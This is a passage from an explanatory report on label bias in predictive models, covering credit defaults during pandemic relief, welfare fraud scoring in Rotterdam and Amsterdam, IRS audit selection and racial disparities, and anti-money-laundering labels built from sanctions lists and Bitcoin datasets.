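Policy can move the label much further than that. In the second quarter of 2020, US unemployment reached almost 15%, which past experience suggested would lead to many more defaults. Cherry, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that delinquency, the share of debt behind on payments, instead fell from 3% to 1.8%. They attribute much of the gap to forbearance, which lets borrowers put off payments. In a draft of their study, *Government and Private Household Debt Relief* (2021), they count over 70 million people who obtained forbearance between March 2020 and May 2021, on loans worth $2.3 trillion.

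Lenders can ordinarily report a loan in forbearance as past due. Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* that the CARES Act, the main US pandemic relief law, required lenders to report such loans as "current". Reported delinquency fell partly because forbearance and other relief eased many household budgets. But a borrower who could not have paid also had the same entry in their credit file as one who kept paying. Goodman and colleagues conclude that payment history probably became a less reliable sign of risk. Lenders may have thought so too, since they did not make credit much easier to get for the borrowers whose scores had risen most.

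Student loans are a clearer case, because for a year credit files left out missed payments that were due. The government paused payments on federal student loans in 2020 and marked delinquent loans as current. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that the median credit score of borrowers who had been behind, but not in default, rose from 501 to 575 within a year. Payments resumed in October 2023, but servicers did not report missed payments for the next 12 months. When a borrower fell more than 90 days behind, the Education Department reset the loan to current.

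The blog's researchers combined credit files with government data and estimated that 15.6% of student loan balances were at least 30 days past due at the end of that year. The official delinquency rate, which starts at 90 days, was below 1%. Reporting resumed in early 2025, and Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) found that the official rate rose to nearly 8% in one quarter. More than 2.2 million newly delinquent borrowers had their credit scores fall by over 100 points. Many of them had presumably been missing payments for months. A model trained on outcomes from the unreported year would have learned that people almost never fall behind on federal student loans.

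Default labels can easily be misread as a measure of borrowers' priorities. The credit-scoring company FICO (2026) ranks five types of debt by how often people who hold two of them fall 90 days behind on each. Student loans ranked second in 2020–2022 and last in 2024–2026. FICO attributes the high ranking in 2020–2022 to pandemic-era accommodations, so the later drop doesn't necessarily show that borrowers came to care less about repaying their student loans.

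The pause also changed the age at which people default. A federal student loan enters default after 270 days of missed payments, so new defaults did not reach credit files until the end of 2025. Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) estimates that 3.6 million borrowers defaulted in the following six months, at an average age of 38.9, compared with 36.4 before the pandemic. Some of them would have defaulted in 2021 without the pause and were four years older when their default was recorded. But the number of borrowers over 50 grew by more than this delay would explain, so part of the shift seems to be real.

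### Effects on scores and models

Past delinquencies are also inputs to credit scores, so a pause can distort both the inputs and the labels in the training data. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15.2% of the US auto loan balances of subprime borrowers (those with scores below 620) were delinquent in the third quarter of 2023. When borrowers were grouped by their scores from the end of 2019 instead, the figure was 10.4%, although delinquency across all borrowers was 3.5% either way. Many of the safer subprime borrowers had moved into higher bands, leaving a smaller and riskier group. Driscoll and colleagues do not present 10.4% as the true rate, because real financial trouble also moves people into the subprime band.

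The figures from Driscoll and colleagues give little sign that people who moved up a band were riskier than their new scores indicated. Delinquency in the next band was 2.6% with current scores and 2.5% with the old ones. Cox Automotive's *End of student loan relief reshapes auto lending* is more pessimistic, citing high rates of severe delinquency as evidence that scores had become worse at predicting how new auto loans would perform. Both could be right, since Driscoll and colleagues excluded loans that had already ended in repossession or a write-off.

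Hiding some past delinquencies may reduce a model's predictive performance only slightly. *Credit Reporting Relief from Natural Disasters* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025) tested a policy of masking delinquencies that occur during natural disasters. Depending on how long the masking lasted, it hid between 2% and 33% of all delinquencies but lowered the AUC for predicting new ones by only 0.1% to 0.5%. Masking every past delinquency lowered it by 1.0%. The rest of a credit file apparently contains much of the same information. But this experiment removed inputs and left the outcomes to be predicted unchanged. When a pause turns those outcomes into zeros, the other columns cannot compensate, because the model learns from the zeros how those columns relate to the outcome.

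### Applicants who never got a loan

Rejected applicants have no repayment label, so credit models are a standard case of selective labels. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) defines reject inference as techniques that correct for this by assigning labels to rejected applicants.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) describes a procedure in which the developer trains a simple model on accepted applicants and uses it to score a random sample of rejected ones. The developer labels the safest-scoring applicants "good" and the riskiest "bad", leaves the rest unlabelled, and repeats the process with a new sample. The developer then trains the final scoring model on the enlarged dataset using a different type of algorithm, which reduces the risk of amplifying the first model's mistakes. In the 2019 paper, a related method outperformed earlier ones on a real credit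 dataset.

Neither safeguard supplies the missing repayment records. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files. A loan officer talks to each of them, lends to 600 and rejects 400. Of the 600, 30 default, or 5%. A model that uses only the files will predict that 5% of the rejected group, or 20 people, would have defaulted too. If the officer was good at spotting risky applicants, the real number might be 60. The 600 repayment records are the same in either case, so the developer has to assume that accepted and rejected people with the same file carry the same risk, or choose a figure for how much riskier the rejected ones are.

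The lender could find out by lending to 100 of the 400, chosen at random. It should see about 15 defaults if the officer was that good and about 5 if her judgement added nothing. This would cost the lender whatever it lost on those loans. Without them, it has no repayment records for the kinds of applicant it always refuses.

### Why keep a fixed threshold?

The statistician David Hand argued in 2001 that there is little point in perfecting a credit model when the good/bad label is itself arbitrary. *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions* takes up this argument and adds that lenders seldom work out what a given threshold costs them. But many large banks use their own models to help calculate how much capital they must hold, and for that purpose a model has to predict default as the regulation defines it, even if 85 days might do as well as 90. Even a model that could detect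 a borrower's true inability to pay would be predicting the wrong event. Brunholm and colleagues limited their label to one year to match the regulation.

A common rule also makes banks comparable. If two banks each held the 1,000 loans above, and one counted defaults from 60 days and the other from 90, they would report default rates of 4% and 2.5%. A supervisor might conclude that the first bank had taken more risk. The rule also prevents a bank from switching to whichever threshold its model predicts best. Some of the data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed switched outcomes in this way. The "unlikely to pay" test leaves banks some room to adjust what counts as default, but much less than a free choice of threshold would.

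The argument is weaker for decisions other than capital. A lender deciding when to start recovering a debt wants to know which late borrowers will resume paying if left alone, because acting too early can drive them away. The lender can keep the legal label for its capital model and train a second model on whether late borrowers catch up.

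## Tax and welfare fraud: which wrongdoing is counted and who is investigated

Unlike a missed loan payment, an incorrect tax return or benefit claim usually goes unnoticed unless someone checks it, and the check may show that the amount was wrong but not why. What a model learns from these checks therefore depends on which errors the agency counted and whose files it checked.

### Fraud, mistake and official error

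A claimant commits fraud by knowingly giving false information in the hope of gaining from it. In an honest mistake, the claimant misreads a rule, forgets a deadline or adds up wrongly. In an official error, the agency causes the wrong payment, for example by entering a monthly rent as a weekly one. Any of these can produce the same overpayment, and an office concerned mainly with recovering the money may record all three under one code.

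Suppose an office does this, and its claimants include 1,000 people with irregular wages and 1,000 with steady wages.

| | Irregular wages | Steady wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lied about income | 10 | 20 |
| Misunderstood or forgot a rule | 120 | 30 |
| Office entered a wrong figure | 30 | 10 |
| Total with the overpayment code | 160 | 60 |

A model trained on the code gives people with irregular wages a 16% risk of overpayment and people with steady wages a 6% risk. These forecasts are accurate, and the office could use them to decide who should get a reminder. But the people with steady wages were twice as likely to lie. If the office uses the scores to assign fraud investigators, it will send them to the group with irregular wages, where only 10 of the 160 overpaid people were dishonest, compared with 20 of 60 in the group with steady wages.

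From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model trained on such a label to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year. The training labels were "yes fraud" and "no fraud". Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and its training inputs, found that "yes fraud" covered both deliberate and unintended breaches of the law.

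Welfare recipients must report changes in their finances or living situation. Rotterdam said it wanted to discover unreported changes quickly because the outcome gets more unpleasant for the resident the longer they go on. An honest mistake matters as much as a lie for this purpose, so a label that covered both suited the job of correcting payments. But "fraud" was the wrong name for a label that included honest mistakes.

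Fraud records can also contain uncorrected official errors. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and that the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system. A model trained on those records before the scandals broke would have learned to flag people who resembled those wrongly accused.

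An agency could count only cases in which someone has proved intent, but these are much rarer. *Tax Fraud* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), separates adjudicated fraud from potential fraud, some of it detected and some not. GAO had to use simulations to estimate the total annual federal loss, which it put at $116 billion to $304 billion. If a model's training data labeled only adjudicated cases as fraud, the positive labels would be more accurate, but many more fraudulent cases would be labeled as non-fraud.

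### How cases entered Rotterdam's data

About half the people in Rotterdam's training data were labelled "yes fraud". When the city chose recipients at random, it found a breach in only about 21% of cases. The training data combined these random checks with investigations of people flagged by the model or named in anonymous tips, and with "theme" investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

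Lighthouse Reports points out that such a mixture can create a false pattern even if nobody intends to discriminate. Suppose 60% of tips lead to a breach but only 20% of theme investigations do, and that these rates are the same for women and men. If 70% of the women in the data came from tips and 30% from theme investigations, and the shares were reversed for men, then 48% of the women and 32% of the men would have the label "yes fraud". A model without data on how each case arose would rate women as riskier.

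The selection also underrepresented people under 27, who made up about 7% of the city's recipients but only 0.4% of the training data (52 people). Age was nonetheless the most important input, and younger people got higher scores. Rotterdam retrained the model every year on data that included the people the model had flagged, which made a feedback loop possible.

Rotterdam withheld the labels from the reporters, so they could not check whether groups with higher scores really broke the rules more often. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than choosing people at random. The city suspended the model in 2021 after failing to remove the bias that its tests had found.

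### Random audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps its random audits separate from its targeted ones, so researchers can study the effect of a label without the effect of selection. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues did this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), using about 148 million tax returns for 2014, the 780,627 targeted audits of those returns, and 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

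Targeted audits make poor training data because they cover people the IRS already suspected and often check only a few items on the return. The IRS also conducts most of them by post and counts taxpayers who don't reply as noncompliant. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of postal audits of one tax credit in which up to 75% of taxpayers were found noncompliant because they did not reply, never received the letter or sent an insufficient reply. A taxpayer who missed the letter after moving house could therefore get the same label as one who claimed a nonexistent child.

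In the National Research Program's random audits, examiners check each return almost line by line. The IRS samples at random within different groups of taxpayers, and researchers weight the results to represent all taxpayers. The audits therefore provide labels even for people whom nobody suspected. But earlier research found that they miss some evasion by people with high incomes, so the labels are imperfect.

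### Estimating a disparity without recorded race

The IRS doesn't record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each return's main filer was Black. They used the filer's first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. Their method assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. This is probably false, so they checked the results against the self-reported race of about 2.5 million taxpayers whom they could match to North Carolina voter records, and found that the probabilities were reasonably accurate.

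They then calculated audit rates in two ways. The first method divides each taxpayer between the groups, so that someone with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. If bᵢ is the probability for return i, and Yᵢ is 1 if the IRS audited it and 0 otherwise, then

Black audit rate = ΣbᵢYᵢ / Σbᵢ.

The rate for everyone else uses 1 − bᵢ in place of bᵢ. If the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same bᵢ, this method understates the gap, because it counts part of each Black taxpayer's audit toward the other group's rate.

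The second method fits a straight line to Y against b and uses the line's values at b = 0 and b = 1 as the estimated audit rates. It overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with a higher b are audited more often, which could happen if certain names and neighbourhoods are associated with low income. Both conditions held in the North Carolina data, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

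The first method gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. The second gave a ratio of 4.7. Elzayn and colleagues found similar gaps in other years between 2010 and 2018.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes. The credit is refundable, so the government pays it out even if the claimant owes no tax. The IRS audits EITC claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but their higher rate of claiming accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. By the first method, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants, and this difference contributed around 70% of the gap. That share ranges from 32% to 83% depending on the method of calculation.

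Software selected most of these returns without using race, so prejudiced examiners are an unlikely explanation. Black claimants tended to underreport larger amounts of tax, but this does not fully explain the disparity, because the IRS audited them at a higher rate within every band of underreporting. Elzayn and colleagues estimated the audit rate in each band by combining targeted and random audits. For example, if 3% of a group had a targeted audit, 20% of those audits found underreporting of a certain size, and random audits showed that 10% of the whole group had underreported by that much, then the audit rate for those people was 3% × 0.20/0.10, or 6%.

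### Two targets from the same audits

Elzayn and colleagues then trained two models on the random audits of EITC claimants. One predicted how many dollars of refundable credits a claimant had wrongly received. The other predicted total underreported tax, which covers those credits as well as hidden income and false deductions. Both models learned from the same people and used largely the same information that the IRS has. The researchers ranked the returns by each prediction and selected the top 1.45%, the actual audit rate for EITC claimants. They also ranked the returns by the true amounts, as a perfect predictor would.

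| How returns were selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the disparity. The selection of training cases cannot explain this, because both models used the same random audits.

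Suppose a woman claims her nephew as a dependent, although he lived with her for only five months and the rules require more than half the year. She wrongly receives $4,000 in credits. A contractor hides so much business income that he appears poor enough for the EITC, so he wrongly receives $2,000 in credits and avoids $20,000 in tax. A model aimed at credits ranks the woman above the contractor, but the order reverses if the model is aimed at all underreported tax.

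The random audits contained many cases like these. Among the returns with the largest credit overclaims, 80% had an ineligible dependent and 27% underreported business income. Among the returns with the largest total underreporting, 86% underreported business income and 27% had an ineligible dependent. By the first method of estimating race, 27% of Black claimants had a dependent error, compared with 16% of others. The people who underreported the most business income were disproportionately non-Black.

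Elzayn and colleagues suggest that marriage rates contribute to the racial difference in dependent errors, though they did not investigate its causes. Someone who lives with an unmarried partner generally can't claim the partner's child, even if they help to support the child. Many of these errors could be honest mistakes about complicated households, but neither target distinguishes mistakes from lies, since both measure dollars.

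The target explains only part of the disparity. The gap between Black and other claimants was 1.08 percentage points with true credit overclaims but 1.75 with predicted ones, so prediction errors added to it. One possible source of these errors is the birth records that the IRS uses to check family relationships. The father's details were missing for 53.6% of children on Black claimants' returns and 36.9% of children on other claimants' returns, which makes it harder to confirm that a Black father is eligible. When the researchers removed six inputs that were unevenly distributed by race, the gap shrank substantially and the model detected about as much overclaiming as before.

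### The cost of switching and the limits on disclosure

Auditing business income takes more time and expertise. The IRS spent an average of $369.70 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income and $23.09 to audit any other EITC return. Switching from credits to total underreporting would raise the share of audited EITC returns that have substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and the average cost of an audit from $33 to about $345.

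Returns selected by predicted total underreporting averaged $10,164 in underreported tax, compared with $5,952 for those selected by predicted credit overclaims. For 1,000 audits, that is about $4.2 million more in detected underreporting for roughly $310,000 more in examination costs. The underreporting figures are what auditors said taxpayers owed, before appeals or collection. The IRS also has a limited number of examiners who can do this work, so Elzayn and colleagues expect it would have to audit fewer EITC claimants, at least at first.

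The IRS let members of the research team see how it selects returns, but its policy barred them from publishing details that could help taxpayers avoid an audit, including which characteristics drive selection and how the IRS scores whether a child is eligible. Outsiders therefore can't examine the real model. The evidence that its target causes the disparity comes from the simulated credit model, which came close to the actual audit rates, and from government documents that describe the main EITC selection program as a search for ineligible credit claims. This evidence is good, though less direct than retraining the IRS's own model would be.

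### Whether tax was misreported, or how much

An agency that counts every kind of underreporting must still choose whether to label each return with a yes or no or with a dollar amount. Suppose one return has a 95% chance of understating tax by $300, and another has a 40% chance of understating it by $20,000. A model trained on whether the understatement exceeds $200 would give the first return the higher score. A model trained on the amount would rank the second higher, because its expected understatement is $8,000, compared with $285 for the first.

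Black and colleagues compared these labels using random audits of taxpayers at all income levels. They let each model select 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate for 2010 to 2014. A model trained on yes-or-no labels selected compliant taxpayers only 3.5% of the time and would have brought in $3.05 billion a year. The same type of model trained on dollar amounts selected compliant taxpayers 23.3% of the time but would have brought in $10.22 billion a year.

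The yes-or-no model mostly selected people with low-to-middle and middle incomes and nobody from the top fifth, although the random audits showed that misreporting was most common and largest near the top. Black and colleagues suggest that misreporting is easier to predict at lower incomes. The model trained on amounts moved most of the audit burden to high earners.

They also tried to correct the yes-or-no model by requiring it to catch the same share of misreporters at each income level. Revenue fell to $0.69 billion, and the model still selected too few of the highest earners. Changing the label worked much better, but it also led to many more audits of people who had done nothing wrong.

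This advantage depends on the budget. With a fixed audit budget of $125 million, the model trained on amounts selected expensive cases that used up the money and brought in $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the yes-or-no model. Selecting returns by expected gain per dollar of audit cost raised revenue for both models, but nearly all the audits were then of people with lower incomes. Some of the lower cost of these audits results from policy, since audits by mail are cheap partly because the IRS counts a failure to reply as noncompliance.

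A label that benefits low earners does not necessarily narrow the racial gap. Elzayn and colleagues found that replacing amounts with a yes-or-no label had no consistent effect on that gap.

### The IRS's reasons and its response

The focus on credits dates from a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement and House Republicans agreed to preserve EITC funding. It also has a practical basis, since the government lists the EITC and two other refundable credits as programs at high risk of improper payments, and an audit before the refund goes out can stop the payment. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reports that about $28.1 billion, or 26.5%, of the money paid through refundable credits in 2025 was improper. But Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize credit overclaims over other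 noncompliance.

IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the Senate Finance Committee in May 2023 that the agency did not use race to select audits and was considering a broader target than EITC overclaims. In September the IRS (2023) said its own research had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised far fewer audits of refundable credits by mail, changed how its risk score used information about where children live, and began testing two alternative selection methods. Werfel (2023), in *Prepared Remarks*, also blamed dishonest tax preparers, who disproportionately serve low-income and minority customers. These preparers may file fraudulent returns for honest taxpayers.

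The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes another problem, which had little to do with labels. The IRS had been taking a fixed number of cases from each stream of work, even though people who claim the EITC early in the tax season differ from those who file late. It has since begun adjusting those numbers as returns arrive.

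*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), confirms that the IRS cut these audits but concludes that the agency still had to define how it would reduce the disparity. The new selection models had not yet produced results.

The IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff in fiscal year 2025 and started about 30% fewer audits of individuals, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026). Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that audits still fall mainly on people with the highest and lowest incomes. Black and colleagues' results suggest that a shortage of examiners could make it harder for the IRS to move away from cheap audits of poor taxpayers.

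### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The IRS models predicted dollar amounts that examiners had found, whereas Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, predicted whether a welfare application would be judged "investigation worthy".

Amsterdam began designing the model in 2019. At the time, caseworkers screened each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to replace the first screening, send fewer people to investigators and find a higher share of incorrect applications. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

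Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out age, gender and nationality. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model with the city's cooperation, found that more than 50% of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the people they screened. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. An advisory council that included benefit recipients called the project disproportionate, saying that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

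The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

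To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones among cases labelled "investigation worthy", and did the opposite among the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and the label without changing any individual label. The difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but parents became worse off relative to people without children.

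Amsterdam then used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in a pilot in 2023. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. If the model flagged an application, an enforcement officer checked whether it deserved investigation, and other staff made the final decision. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

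### Separating the label from the threshold and the fairness measure

The city flagged any application that scored above 0.56, and this probably produced too many flags because the model had learned from data in which positives were far too common. Suppose half the training cases are positive but only 7% of real applications are, and positives and negatives otherwise look the same in both. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 0.07/0.93 corrects for the rarity of real positives and gives odds of about 0.096, or a probability of only 9%. This estimate is rough because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, not the true rate. Lighthouse Reports concludes that a higher threshold would have fixed the problem, but raising it would not have changed the order in which the model ranked applicants, which came from the labels.

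Whether the model looked biased, and against whom, depended partly on the fairness measure. Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. In Lighthouse's figures for the original model, this was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch applicants. Another measure is the share of each group's flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants (39.6%) than for non-Dutch applicants (33.3%).

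The two measures disagree because the labels differ between the groups. The same figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants were labelled as worth investigating. If non-Dutch applicants' applications really contained more errors, the model had learned a real difference, and reweighting made it less accurate. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect these applicants, reweighting removed some of that prejudice from the model. Changing the threshold or fairness measure cannot show which explanation is right, because each test counts a flag as wrong only when staff judged that the application did not deserve investigation.

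The reversal in the pilot is harder to explain. Lighthouse Reports could not attribute it to the threshold alone, and chance may have played a part. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean that it wrongly flagged about 26 more women than men. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in thirteen.

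Amsterdam has gone back to screening by caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told reporters that this also meant choosing a biased process. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

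## Financial crime: sanctions lists and reports of suspicion

Amsterdam's caseworkers judged the applications in front of them, but many official labels for financial crime come from people who were doing a different job. A government can put people and organizations on a sanctions list to cut them off from the financial system, and a bank must by law report customers it suspects, without either having to establish that anyone committed a crime.

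### Screening against a list and predicting from it

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with. A bank checking whether a new customer is listed can treat the list as the right answer. The bank's software may confuse two people with the same name or miss an unusual spelling, but staff can settle most doubts by comparing dates of birth and passport numbers, without needing to know whether the listed person did anything wrong.

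Even this task requires information about ownership as well as names. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) explains that sanctions also apply to any entity owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more blocked persons. If two listed people each own 30% of a company, the bank must refuse to deal with it even though the company is not on the list.

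A developer might instead train a classifier on the listed names to look for unlisted wrongdoers. The list is a poor proxy label for this purpose because governments don't list wrongdoers at random or in order of the harm they do. The executive order that the Treasury cited against Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, covers cyber activity from outside the US that threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy. A hacker who works alone in Ohio and steals from his neighbours may go to prison without ever being listed. Officials also need enough evidence to identify a target, so a launderer who hides well is less likely to be listed than a careless one.

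Foreign policy affects removals from the list as well as additions. The Treasury describes the goal of sanctions as "not to punish, but to bring about a positive change in behavior". It can therefore remove someone whose behavior has changed, whatever they did before. A model trained on the list learns which targets the US government could identify and chose to sanction. Its predictions may help a bank anticipate the next designation, but they are weaker evidence about who launders money.

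### How Elliptic labelled Bitcoin transactions

Cryptocurrencies are convenient for studying these labels because a blockchain, the public ledger behind a currency such as Bitcoin, records every payment between addresses. The ledger does not record who controls an address, so someone has to work that out before a transaction can be labeled.

Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, released a dataset that researchers still use widely. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, supplied 203,769 transactions from 49 periods about two weeks apart. It labelled 4,545 of them (2%) illicit and 42,019 (21%) licit. The status of the other 157,205 is unknown. The labels are the company's judgements, but researchers treat them as ground truth, as they do official labels.

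The label depends on who sent the money. A transaction is labelled illicit if Elliptic placed the sender in a category such as ransomware, scams or terrorist organisations, and licit if the sender was in a category such as exchanges or miners. Under this rule, a ransomware gang's payment for web hosting is labelled illicit, but a thief's withdrawal of stolen money from an exchange is labelled licit because the exchange controls the sending address.

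Elliptic classified senders partly by rules of thumb. For example, a business that combines many addresses in one payment saves on fees but becomes easier to trace, so Elliptic considered it more likely to be legitimate. The number of input addresses is also one of the models' 166 features, so a model could score well partly by learning Elliptic's rules.

Weber and colleagues trained their models on the first 34 periods and tested them on the last 15. Of the transactions that their random forest (a vote among many decision trees) flagged as illicit, 95.6% had that label (the model's precision). The model found 67.0% of the illicit transactions in the test (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, was 0.788. These figures cover only transactions whose senders Elliptic had categorised.

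In the 43rd period, a dark market (an online market for illegal goods) closed. Every model then did badly, including a random forest that the researchers retrained after each period. The models had apparently learned what illicit payments looked like while the market was open, and this did not carry over to later ones.

### Newer datasets and sanctioned addresses

Later datasets label larger units than a single transaction. According to *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), Elliptic++ derives a label for each address from the classes of its transactions, which gives 14,266 illicit addresses, 251,088 licit ones and 557,588 unknown.

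Bellei, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The Shape of Money Laundering*, labelled 121,810 small networks of Bitcoin payments and called 2,763 of them suspicious. A suspicious network contains a path from an illicit owner, such as a scam, to a licit service, such as an exchange. Bellei and colleagues assume that such a path probably shows laundering if the money did not change hands on the way. But a blockchain doesn't show whether the money changed hands. If a scammer pays a web designer who then deposits her fee at an exchange, the path can look the same as one that shows laundering. Their best model found 245 of the 291 suspicious networks in the test, but it also flagged 765 licit ones.

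Neither dataset has a separate class for sanctioned addresses. *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026) includes one in its labels for 16,433 Ethereum wallets that had used stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. "Cybercrime" wallets (36.5%) belong to hackers and scammers whom security firms or community alerts had identified. "Blocklisted" wallets (14.8%) are those that a government had sanctioned or a stablecoin's issuer had frozen. The rest are "normal". Separating conduct from legal status lets a developer choose which to predict.

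Juvinski and colleagues found that their model could distinguish the two flagged classes, and that sanctioned wallets left "constrained, static footprints". Some of this inactivity may be an effect of the listing, because a frozen wallet can't send its stablecoins and the features summarise each wallet's history up to August 2025, including any time after the freeze.

Juvinski and colleagues also made their normal class unusually clean by removing any wallet within two or three steps of a known illicit one. One of the model's features counts second-degree links to flagged wallets, so that count is always zero for normal wallets. They acknowledge that the feature and the labels draw on the same sources, but defend the feature as an imitation of the first check that compliance teams make. The test still leaves out a common hard case, the ordinary customer who once traded with someone close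 to a hacker.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Compliance in a Pseudonymous World*, instead widened the positive class. They began with 592 addresses from OFAC's list and Israeli seizure orders, then added nearly every unlabelled address that had dealt directly with one of these, as a "laundering intermediary". One of their networks has 24,769 positives, at least 97% of which came from neither source. Direct dealings with a listed address are a reasonable cause for concern, and compliance teams do check for them. But anyone can send cryptocurrency to a stranger without the stranger's consent, so a person's address could be labelled positive without that person having done anything. Mao and colleagues present the score as a way to prioritise cases for investigators.

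### Tornado Cash: the same deposit under four legal situations

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides the link between the sender and the recipient of cryptocurrency. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes how it works. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool, together with a code derived from a secret number. Later the user submits a mathematical proof that they know the secret number behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the pool pays 1 ETH to a new address. Because everyone in a pool pays in the same amount, nobody can match deposits to withdrawals by value.

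OFAC designated Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. The Treasury said people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. Other people used it for privacy. Six users sued, and the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour on 26 November 2024.

*Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* (Levin, McDonald and colleagues) explains that the law allows the government to block "property". Tornado Cash's pools are immutable smart contracts, programs that nobody can alter or remove from the blockchain. The court reasoned that nobody can own such a program or keep others from using it, so it isn't property. It noted that the pools had kept running while the sanctions were in force and that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. The court did not decide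 whether OFAC could designate Tornado Cash as an organisation.

The US Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash on 21 March 2025, according to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. The delisting covered the website and the smart contracts but left Roman Semenov, one of the developers, under sanctions, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

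Suppose four people each deposit 1 ETH in the same pool, whose address was on OFAC's list throughout the designation.

| Date of deposit | Legal situation | Listed on that day? | Label from a list downloaded on 1 January 2025 | Label from a list downloaded on 1 January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August 2022 | Day before designation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 August 2022 | Day after designation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
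| 27 November 2024 | Day after the ruling | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 22 March 2025 | Day after delisting | 0 | No deposit yet | 0 |

The program treated all four deposits identically. The labels differ only because of what OFAC did and when the developer downloaded the list.

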